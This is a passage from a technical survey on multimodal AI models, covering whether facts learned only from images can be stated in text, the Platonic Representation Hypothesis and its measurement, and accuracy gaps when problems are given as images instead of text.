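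Other researchers have searched for shared concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) applied them to models that represent pictures and captions in the same vector space. Most features responded mainly to pictures or mainly to text. Many of these features formed "bridges", pairs of one picture feature and one text feature that respond to related content and point in similar directions.

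The separation may partly come from the method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used an autoencoder that selects features in steps, with each step explaining what the earlier ones left unexplained. The early steps captured whether the input was a picture or text, and later steps found features common to both. A picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" could start with different features and end with the same one. Neither study tested recall, and both examined joint embeddings, so they provide little evidence about whether a language backbone links a name to a detail learned only from images.

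### Separate layers for text and images

Some developers, for good reason, build multimodal models that send text and visual tokens through different feed-forward layers but let them share attention. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared several degrees of sharing. The researchers measured the effect on text using the plain coloured backgrounds again, and the effect on images using similarly simple text. The table compares the results with those of models trained on one modality alone. Negative numbers are improvements.

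| What text and images have separately | Change in text perplexity | Change in image-generation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |

Separating the final normalisation along with the feed-forward layers also reduced the benefit. With everything separate, the results were almost the same as for the single-modality models. The best design in this experiment shares attention and separates the feed-forward layers, which researchers think store most facts.

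This should make facts learned only from images harder to recall in text, for the same reason that Frozen could not recall them. A text-only query does not use the image-side feed-forward layers, so nothing stored only there can affect the answer. The next table applies the same argument to the other parts of a model.

| Weights that store the fact | Can they affect an answer given directly in text? |
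|---|---|
| Vision encoder or adapter | No |
| Image-side feed-forward layers | No |
| Network that turns the backbone's output into pixels | No |
| Shared attention | Yes |
| Text-side or shared feed-forward layers | Yes |

Recall is still possible when text and images have separate layers, because even training on images involves text. With the prompt "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey", the name passes through the text-side layers and the jersey through the image-side layers. The text-side layers might look up the number, which attention would then carry to the part of the image where the 10 belongs. Or they might only identify the player, and the image-side layers would supply his number. Both solutions lower the loss, but only the first stores the number in the layers that process typed questions. When all tokens share the same feed-forward layers, both solutions store the number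 in weights that also process text.

Separate layers should reduce text-only recall on average, and how much depends on how often training arrives at the second solution. A unified model could avoid this limit by drawing the jersey before it answers, because it would then use its image-side layers too.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compares designs by perplexity and image loss, so it does not test the prediction. BAGEL has separate branches for understanding and generation, so its poor results after bridging are loosely consistent with the prediction. But BAGEL also differs in many other ways from the other two models that Li and colleagues tested, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of separate layers.

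A proper test would train two models that differ only in whether text and images share feed-forward layers. Researchers could teach both models the same facts, count how many of the facts each can draw and how many of those it can also state, and compare the results. To find where a model with separate layers stores the jersey numbers, they could restore one set of layers to its original weights. If the model still drew the right numbers after its image-side layers were restored, the numbers would have to be in weights that text also uses, or in the parts that handle pixels if those had changed too.

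Image-side layers seem to contribute less when a developer introduces images late. In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained models on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text, then added images for another 200 billion tokens. The image-side layers started from random weights each time. The more text a model had trained on before images were added, the weaker the output of these layers was and the less attention the model paid to visual tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness". It might mean that more of what the model learns from images is stored in weights that text also uses, which would favour recall. It is at least as likely that these models learn less from images, since their visual abilities were also worse. The strength of a layer's output does not show which explanation is right, because it does not measure which facts the layer contains.

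### Why storage is not enough

Some models cannot state facts they learned from images even when those facts are certainly stored in weights that text uses. Aerni and colleagues trained only the language backbones of Janus-Pro and Harmon, and both models still showed modal aphasia. Storing a fact in weights used for text is therefore necessary but not sufficient for stating it directly.

A model trained to generate images may look up a fact correctly but be unable to state it in text. When the prompt contains a person's name, training rewards any internal vector that leads the model to paint red hair, whether or not later layers can also turn that vector into the word "red". Wu and colleagues' colour experiments do not rule this out, because they examined only pictures that the model received. A model may represent red hair differently when it processes a photograph than when it prepares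 to generate one.

This would explain why bridging examples work for some facts, such as the shapes of badges. The examples would teach the model to turn into words the vectors it already uses for drawing.

When a model is trained to understand images, recall can fail before the lookup. Wen and colleagues' model retained some information about the numbers printed on its training portraits, but typing the person's name did not retrieve it, perhaps because training had never required the model to go from the name to the number.

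Researchers could distinguish these two failures with the kind of classifier that Venhoff and colleagues used. They would train a model to draw the badges, give it each name in text, and save its internal vectors. They would then train a classifier to identify the badge shapes from the vectors for half of the names and test it on the other half. If the classifier succeeded where the model's own answers failed, the model would already be retrieving the shape from the typed name and would only be unable to put it into words. If the classifier failed too, the model might not be retrieving the shape, or the vectors might hold it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to read.

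## Whether vision models and language models converge on the same representations

A multimodal model can give a picture and its caption similar vectors because it was trained on both. Some researchers think that models trained separately on pictures and on text also develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and capable models would learn the same things about it from either.

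The evidence supports less convergence than the hypothesis claims, and even perfect convergence would not make a fact learned only from images available in text. It could therefore still matter whether a model learned Arvenbrock's number from a photograph or from a sentence.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Neural networks also tend toward simple solutions, so large models are less likely to each end up with a different complicated one.

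They also prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one description. In this world, a contrastive model learns which observations tend to occur close together. It gives observations a and b vectors whose inner product is, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If robins often appear near nests, it is high for "robin" and "nest". It is the same whether it is computed from pictures or descriptions, since each picture corresponds to one description, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same inner products.

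In a small test on real data, Huh and colleagues counted how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs, and compared the result with how two language models arrange colour words. The photographs and the language models both gave roughly the layout of human colour perception, so a model can learn something from text alone about how colours relate.

The proof depends on pictures and descriptions carrying the same information, but real captions leave things out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and say that two models cannot fully converge if they have access to fundamentally different information. An image-only fact is missing from the text, so the proof does not apply to it.

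### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give a set of pictures to the vision model and their captions to the language model. The vectors the two models produce can't be compared directly, because the models may use different numbers of dimensions and assign them differently. But researchers can still check whether pictures that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model.

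The mutual nearest-neighbour score does this by counting. For each item i, let S_img(i) be the k items whose pictures are nearest to its picture, and S_txt(i) the k items whose captions are nearest to its caption. For n items, the score is

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_img(i) ∩ S_txt(i)| / k.

It is 1 if all the neighbours match and 0 if none do. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2, listing the nearest neighbour first.

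| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | duckling, robin | robin, duckling | 2 of 2 |
| Duckling | canary, robin | robin, canary | 2 of 2 |
| Robin | duckling, canary | canary, duckling | 2 of 2 |
| Bus | lorry, robin | lorry, canary | 1 of 2 |
| Lorry | bus, robin | bus, canary | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.8. Random neighbours would give an expected score of k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5, so 0.8 is only 0.3 above chance.

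With k = 1, only each item's nearest neighbour counts. The two models give the same nearest neighbour for the bus and the lorry but for none of the birds, so the score falls to 2/5 = 0.4, compared with 0.25 by chance. Both models separate birds from vehicles, but they differ on which birds are most alike. The vision model might place the canary closest to the duckling because both are yellow, while the language model places it closest to the robin.

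Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10 nearest neighbours. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also raised the score, as expected if missing information limits convergence.

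The highest score was about 0.16, so the models shared on average 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Larger collections and newer models

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement on much larger collections. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles to match, so both models match it to those. With millions of pictures, the vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model can match its caption to one about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they are no longer the same.

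With DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA, the scores fell sharply.

| Number of neighbours | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

At 15 million pairs and k = 10, the models share about one neighbour for every 12 items. This is far more than the 10/15,000,000 expected by chance. But identical representations would share all ten neighbours for every item, however large the collection, so the low score is evidence against full convergence.

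Using a fixed number of neighbours, k, makes the test stricter in the larger collection. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a ten-thousandth of 1% of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% instead, the score stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models fell much less as the collections grew, so the stricter test does not make every comparison fail.

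Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the upward trend. In a comparison of 55 language models, the stronger recent ones did not follow the original trend line on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. The line predicted their alignment less accurately than their average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures close to ordinary text prediction, but Koepke and colleagues consider these less informative because recent models already score near the maximum on them. The only vision model they used was DINOv2, though the result was the same for all four of its sizes. Better vision models might still raise the alignment scores.

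Short captions could explain some of the disagreement, so the researchers had Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They then compared how vision models and language models rank the distances between all pairs of pictures. Agreement rose with description length up to about 100 to 250 words, then stayed at 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

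Vision and language models also share some structure within categories, which doesn't fit neatly with the division into shared categories and unshared details. When the researchers ranked distances only within each category, agreement between the two kinds of model rose to 77–85% of the level between two vision models. But these measurements concern general resemblance between pictures, and two photographs of the same jersey with different numbers would be alike in almost every respect.

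### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raise a different concern about the evidence, which is that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. This particularly affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares the similarities among all items, including distant ones. When the number of items is limited, the CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Larger models also have more layers, so taking the highest score over all pairs of layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

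Their correction, called calibration, shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeats the whole measurement, including the search over layers. After many shuffles, the researchers find a threshold τ that a random pairing would exceed about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

Suppose the original score is 0.40 and shuffled captions give a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated score is then 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14.

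Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the mutual nearest-neighbour score and ability stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

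Koepke and colleagues interpret this result differently because Gröger and colleagues also used about 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours. Each "local" neighbourhood is therefore the nearest 1% of the pictures, which mostly reflects broad categories. On this view, the agreement that remains after calibration is the same coarse agreement that remains in larger collections, and neither result supports the claim that the models converge on details.

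Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the studies disagree partly because they test for different things. They arrange the tests in a lattice, a partial order in which one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. For example, if one model places three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another model places them at 1, 4 and 9, the models agree on the order of the neighbours but not on the distances. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on all distances, which is at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, which are near the bottom.

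Shi and colleagues also find a problem with calibrating the highest score over all layers. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even when the highest real score comes from another pair. In the first generation of LLaMA models, this calibration turned an upward trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). Calibration did not reverse the trend when the researchers chose the middle or last layer in advance. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement remains an open question.

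They attribute the drop in larger collections at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe a fixed k as a finer test as the collection grows. But the finer scale alone does not explain why models of the same modality did so much better on the same test. The most defensible reading is that vision and language models share a good deal of coarse structure, and that how much finer structure they share depends on the measure.

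Other disputes matter less for recall. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, claim that vision models move towards the structure of language more than language models move towards the structure of vision. The two directions differ by only 0.010 on their asymmetric score, and their own simulations show that a difference in how tightly the vectors cluster could alone produce such an asymmetry. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different modalities share semantic structure but sees no good reason for the further claim about an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such similarity measures cannot settle what a representation is about.

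### Moving words from one model to another

The best evidence for convergence may be how easily researchers can translate between models. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Such a map would be unlikely to work if the two models represented things in unrelated ways. Some groups have matched pictures with words without paired examples, though Koepke and colleagues point out that these successes come from restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories.

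Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a vector taken from one model has the right effect in another. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal vectors that most increases its tendency to produce that word. For word s at layer ℓ, this is

v_s = J_ℓᵀ u_s,

where u_s is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and J_ℓ is a matrix that describes how small changes at layer ℓ affect the final layer, averaged over many inputs.

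They then looked for a single rotation R that brings one model's word vectors as close as possible to another's, by minimising

Σ_s ‖R v_s(A) − v_s(B)‖²

over a set of words, after centring both sets of vectors. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can work well only if the models arrange the words in much the same way.

In one test, the researchers used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from the vector space of Llama-3.1-8B, which learned only from text, to that of the visual part of Qwen3-VL-2B. The words did not include "dog" or "elephant". The researchers subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to the visual tokens of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

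Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, this changed the answer to the new object 87% of the time, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. In another test, the researchers put two dog photographs side by side and changed the visual tokens of only one. Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with less than 0.1% without the added vector. Rotations fitted on wrongly matched words never worked.

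These results are hard to explain if the two models' arrangements are unrelated. But much of the shared structure may be simple, because rotations from GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on how often words occur together, changed the answer 51% of the time. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank input, Qwen3-VL still named the new object 32% of the time, so the rotated vector does more than change how the model processes the photograph.

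Qwen3-VL has also trained on pictures with text, which could have produced the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had learned 1,000 categories from pictures without any text. Vectors from language models still raised the score of the intended category, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own vector did. Transfer in the other direction reached 20%. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers went to closely related categories, for example to other dog breeds if the intended category was one breed. This fits the finding that models trained on different modalities agree best on broad categories.

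The classifiers had not learned from text, but they had learned named categories that people chose. DINOv2, which learns without such categories, did not match the language models in this test, although its arrangement of pictures resembles theirs. This kind of transfer may therefore require training on named categories.

### From a shared arrangement to a shared fact

If vision and language models arrange their representations of the same things in the same way, one could argue that a multimodal model can treat a picture and its description as equivalent. Whatever it learns from the picture would then be available when it receives the words.

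The evidence suggests that vision models and language models arrange broad categories similarly. A shirt number is a much finer detail, and none of these studies tests whether the models agree about such details. But suppose the two arrangements were identical, even in those details.

Even if a multimodal model arranges pictures and words in the same way, it may not treat them as equivalent, because the two arrangements can use different coordinates. Let r be a list of numbers that represents a robin. A model could represent a picture of a robin as (r, 0) and the word "robin" as (0, r), and do the same for everything else. All distances between pictures would then equal the corresponding distances between words, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score would be 1. But the inner product of any picture's representation with any word's would be 0, so a change that training on pictures makes to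 a shared weight matrix would have no effect on words at that layer.

Murphy and Brostow's rotation removes this kind of difference, but they had to fit it to known pairs of words. A multimodal model can learn a similar mapping from captioned pictures. Suppose also that it has done so, and gives "10" in a photograph the same vector as "10" in a sentence.

It still has to know that the number belongs to Arvenbrock. Consider two models with the same four vectors: a for Arvenbrock, d for Dulmark (the other invented player), t for 10 and h for 31. Each vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Model A has learned both players' numbers from pictures and stores them in the matrix

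W = t aᵀ + h dᵀ.

When it receives Arvenbrock's name, the matrix gives

W a = t (aᵀa) + h (dᵀa) = t,

which is 10. Model B has never processed the pictures, and its matrix contains neither link, so W a = 0. The two models arrange the names and numbers identically, and every measure of similarity applied to the four vectors gives its maximum. Only model A can say what number Arvenbrock wears. A third model with the two links swapped would have the same arrangement and answer 31.

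The link may, however, change the arrangement of vectors in later layers. After the lookup, model A's vector for Arvenbrock contains the vector for 10, so it may move closer to the vectors for other players who wear 10. Researchers could look for a particular fact this way if they compared the right names at the right layer. But the published scores average over pictures of many kinds of things, so changes to a few names' vectors would hardly affect them.

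Similarity between separately trained models, however close, cannot link a name to a number that appears only in pictures. Suppose Arvenbrock and Dulmark swap numbers in every picture while the text stays the same. A language model trained on that text would be unchanged, so it could not indicate who wears 10. The vision model's representations may change, but the language model has no access to them. A multimodal model can learn the number because it trains on the pictures, whether or not separately trained models converge.

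*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) adds evidence that models with similar vectors can give different answers. The study used CKA to compare language models on 800 reasoning problems. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before the models appeared to settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Pairs of models were also slightly more similar on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on those where their answers matched (0.906).

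The exact numbers may be inflated, because Usama and Chang did not calibrate for chance and CKA is especially prone to inflation with a few hundred problems and vectors thousands of numbers long. In a separate comparison, untrained models were even more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score can evidently come from the architecture alone. The study covers only text, but it gives another reason not to infer what models can say from how similar their vectors are.

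### Making a link cheaper to learn

Convergence could still help a multimodal model learn such links, because a model that already represents a photographed 10 much like the word "10" only has to associate that representation with Arvenbrock. Huh and colleagues make the related suggestion that paired pictures and text may help mainly by reducing the number of examples models need.

A model could need far fewer captions, because a single rotation applies to everything. The rotation that Murphy and Brostow fitted on 1,446 words also worked for words outside that set. Similarly, captions for common objects might teach a model to connect pictures and words for rarer ones. This would help most with facts about unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties, such as a particular player and a particular number.

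Li and colleagues' bridging examples roughly test this idea. Practice with 25 jerseys did not help any of the three models state the numbers of the other 25 directly, though 25 may be too few examples to learn a general mapping from drawn numbers to written ones. The CLEVR models learned to answer questions faster after generation training, but this is not evidence that separate models converge.

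Convergence is another reason to test recall with invented facts. A language model can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow, so a multimodal model that correctly answers a question about how colours relate may have learned the answer from text rather than pictures.

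## The same problem given as text and as an image

Researchers test whether a model treats pictures and words as interchangeable by giving it the same problem twice, once as text and once with some or all of it as an image. If the model does, it should solve the problem equally well in either form. The modality gap is the accuracy with text minus the accuracy with the image, so it is positive when a model does better with text.

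This test has three versions. Some researchers turn the whole problem into an image of text, which the model only has to read. Others keep the sentence but replace single words with pictures, such as a picture of a canary for the word "canary", so the model has to recognise what kind of thing each picture shows. In the third version, a photograph replaces the name of a particular person or place, and the model has to recognise the subject before it can recall a fact about it.

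### Whole problems as images

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same problems as text, as images and in a mixed form. None answered consistently, even when the researchers controlled for misread words. Models with more similar vectors for matching text and images tended to be more consistent, so similar representations may help, though this is only a correlation.

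In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They tested six open models and GPT-5.2 on seven benchmarks. For five of the benchmarks, they rendered the problems as black text on a white background. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. In the last column, the model transcribed the image and then received its own transcript as a new text question.

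| Model | Text | Image | Transcribe, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower with images than with text, and InternVL3-8B scored 35 points lower, while the other five models did about as well with images or better. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, InternVL3-8B lost 26 points and no other model lost more than 8. The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the maths problems when the image contained everything, but only 4.5% when a short typed instruction accompanied the image. Difficulty reading images cannot explain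 that drop, because the model had to read the same problem from the image both times.

The last column shows that Qwen3-VL-8B can read these problems well enough to solve nearly all of them, which rules out misreading as the main cause of its gap. The control is harder to interpret for InternVL3-8B and Pixtral, which did better with their own transcripts than with the original text. The two-step procedure must have changed something besides the input, perhaps how much working the models wrote out.

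### Shorter answers

Sun and colleagues argue that models reason less when a problem is given as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. In one problem, a hiker on a 12-mile trail covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. The model answered 6 when given the text, after working out that she had one hour left for the last 6 miles. It wrote only "12" when given the image.

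The researchers then classified 4,195 wrong answers, with GPT-5.2 proposing categories and people reviewing them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on text and 16.7% of errors on images, and formatting errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The researchers conclude that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses the step-by-step working that would catch arithmetic mistakes.

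The error counts do not support the claim about knowledge because they are shares of all errors, and a model with a modality gap makes more errors on images. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 6% of the maths problems wrong as text and 69% wrong as images, so an error category whose share stayed the same would still contain about eleven times as many errors on images. The annotators also disagreed most about whether an error was factual or due to faulty reasoning.

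Fine-tuning gives better evidence. Sun and colleagues collected a model's own correct solutions to about 7,000 text problems, paired each with an image of the problem, and trained the model to write the same solution from the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on new maths problems given as images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, within 1.4 points of its accuracy on text. The gap between InternVL3-8B's accuracy on text and on images also almost disappeared. Although the training used only maths problems, it also narrowed the two models' gaps on MMLU, to 2.8 and 7.2 points.

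The vision encoder stayed frozen during that training, so its output must already have contained the words and numbers that the model needed. But when the researchers trained only the encoder, accuracy still reached 85.3%. The language model could evidently write out its working for an image if the image's vectors took a suitable form. Short answers may therefore result from a mismatch between image and text vectors, as van Sprang and colleagues' correlation suggests, rather than being a separate cause. Sun and colleagues say that their evidence does not fully establish causation, and they ran each training experiment once.

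### Ordinary documents

Sun and colleagues also used images of real documents and found much smaller gaps. On 100 questions about Wikipedia pages, the five open models they tested ranged from 3.5 points better with a screenshot than with text to 12 points worse. On questions about scientific papers, every model did better with images of the pages. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images. The researchers suggest that real pages resemble the models' training data more than artificial renderings do.

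The results on scientific papers only weakly support this explanation. When the researchers rendered the papers' text themselves, GPT-5.2 still scored about 71%, so about 19 of the 25 points it gained don't depend on how real pages look. The researchers report in the main text that they removed questions that depend on figures or tables, but in an appendix they label the same scores as coming from those questions. If the appendix is right, the page images contained answers that the text lacked. The tasks also differ, since finding a statement in a document takes less working than solving a maths problem.

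Sun and colleagues found that changing the font of rendered problems moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and that a handwriting font reduced it by far the most. Van Sprang and colleagues found that colour and resolution made a difference but font did not. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to having measured accuracy, whereas Van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. The handwriting font may explain it instead, since the other fonts Sun and colleagues tested did little harm.

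### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual words and phrases in MMLU questions with generated pictures. Its 1,516 questions have an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models tested scored lower with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points, with an average drop of 19.6.

In a closer look at nine models, the gap averaged 13.5 points for questions with one picture and around 20 points for questions with more than one. The gap would grow faster if each picture had an independent 13.5% chance of spoiling the answer, since five pictures would then spoil about half of the answers (1 − 0.865⁵ ≈ 0.52). The surrounding text probably helps a model work out what an unclear picture represents, although the groups also contain different questions, which may affect the comparison.

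Two controls narrow down the cause. In one, Hua and colleagues restored the original text and added blank white images of the same size as the pictures, because a picture takes up many more tokens than a word. In the other, they replaced each word with an image of the printed word. The table gives accuracy for six of the nine models.

| Model | Text | Text with blank images | Printed words | Pictures |
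|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Adding blank images changed accuracy by at most one point, so longer input does not explain the loss. Seven of the nine models lost little accuracy when the words were printed in an image, which means that they can use information that arrives through the vision encoder. Most of their loss comes from having to recognise what a picture shows. For the other two, LLaVA-OV-7B and the small InternVL3-1B, nearly all of the loss already appeared with printed words, so their difficulty begins with reading the words.

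Too little reasoning does not explain this gap well. When Hua and colleagues told three ordinary models to solve the problems step by step, accuracy rose on both the text and image versions, but the gap grew by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and shrank by about as much for the 8-billion-parameter model. Models trained to reason at length had smaller gaps, averaging 10.1 points against 25.5 for the rest. These models are also stronger in general, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B still has a smaller gap than the ordinary version, 10.9 points against 18.4. Training a model to reason may teach it to examine pictures more carefully, which an instruction to think step by step does not do.

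Some of the gap may arise because a picture doesn't convey exactly the same thing as the word it replaces. Two people who chose from four options identified 92% and 89% of the concepts in a sample. With 4.6 pictures per question, a person making independent mistakes at these rates would misread at least one picture in 32–41% of questions. The true figure is probably lower, because the mistakes clustered in specialised subjects such as virology. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer when captions of the pictures replaced the missing words, so the pictures were clear enough for at least one model.

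The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly as text, but did not require any model to answer correctly with the pictures in place. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, nine models kept the same ranking, but the smallest gap, Gemini 3 Flash's, grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points. Photographs found on the web gave larger gaps than generated pictures.

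Training on text with some words replaced by pictures reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's gap to 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same examples as plain text. This is a far smaller improvement than Sun and colleagues achieved with maths problems rendered as images. Their model could already read the input and only had to learn to treat it like text, whereas a model must learn more than that to recognise thousands of kinds of object.

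### Photographs in place of names

Early research on named subjects tested models that are now old. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as who Robin Williams's spouse is, giving either his name or his photograph. For each model, they kept only the people, landmarks, paintings and logos that it had correctly named from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture. The gap was 12.1 percentage points for a LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters and 4.3 percentage points for Qwen2-VL.

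The models could name every subject in the test, so a simple failure to recognise the picture cannot explain these gaps. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the models recognised the subject too late in their layers to look up facts about it. Consistent with this, the models often named the person in the picture when asked for that person's spouse or parent. But the researchers also compared subjects that two of the models could identify from early layers with those that took longer. If late recognition were the whole problem, the early group should have had smaller gaps. Its gaps were slightly larger, at 18.2 and 18.3 points compared with 15.4 and 17.0 for the later group. This counts against late recognition as the whole explanation, though the identity may be present early without reaching the part of the model that looks up the fact.

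Venhoff and colleagues later found that the gap was small or absent in models trained on images from the start. GPT-4o answered 77% of their questions correctly when given the name and 73% when given the picture, and two Gemma-3 models did equally well with both. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score to 79% with either. The larger gain with pictures is consistent with late recognition, but it would also appear if models reasoned too little about pictures. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare a model that writes only the name before answering with one that writes an equally long description without the name.

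Both studies excluded pictures that the model could not identify, but *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept them in. It tested four recent reasoning models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, on 1,257 questions. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the subject for something else, and the models corrected 84.9% of these when they received the subject's name instead of the picture. Naming the subject therefore removed about 65% of all the errors (0.763 × 0.849 ≈ 0.65), which means that the models knew those answers but could not recall them from the picture.

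These models already write thousands of tokens before answering, and what they write about matters more than how much they write. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time and inserted a sentence into its reasoning. A sentence about a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. The models had evidently learned what the keys meant but had not singled them out.

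Kim and Ji (2024) reported in *Finer* that the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 almost always recognised the broad category of a plant or animal, such as a bird, but named the exact species only 1.6% of the time. It did better when given a written list of the species' visible features instead of the picture. The list is an easier test, because someone has already picked out the features that matter. But a classifier trained on the image vectors also did much worse after the adapter had converted them for the language model, so some detail was lost before the language model could use it.

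No single explanation covers all three versions of the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B reads a rendered maths problem correctly but fails to work through it. With pictures of objects, and with famous subjects in current models, failures of recognition account for most of the loss. Late recognition could plausibly explain the gap that remained in the LLaVA models after they had named the subject, but newer models show little of that gap.

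### The reverse of recalling an image-only fact

All these tests check whether a picture lets models recall knowledge that they learned mostly from text. A text-only question about Arvenbrock's jersey instead tests whether they can recall knowledge learned from images when asked in text. The table lists the four combinations.

| Where the model learned the fact | The question names the subject | The question shows the subject |
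|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary recall | Recall from a photograph |
| Images | Text-only recall of an image-only fact | Visual recall of an image-only fact |

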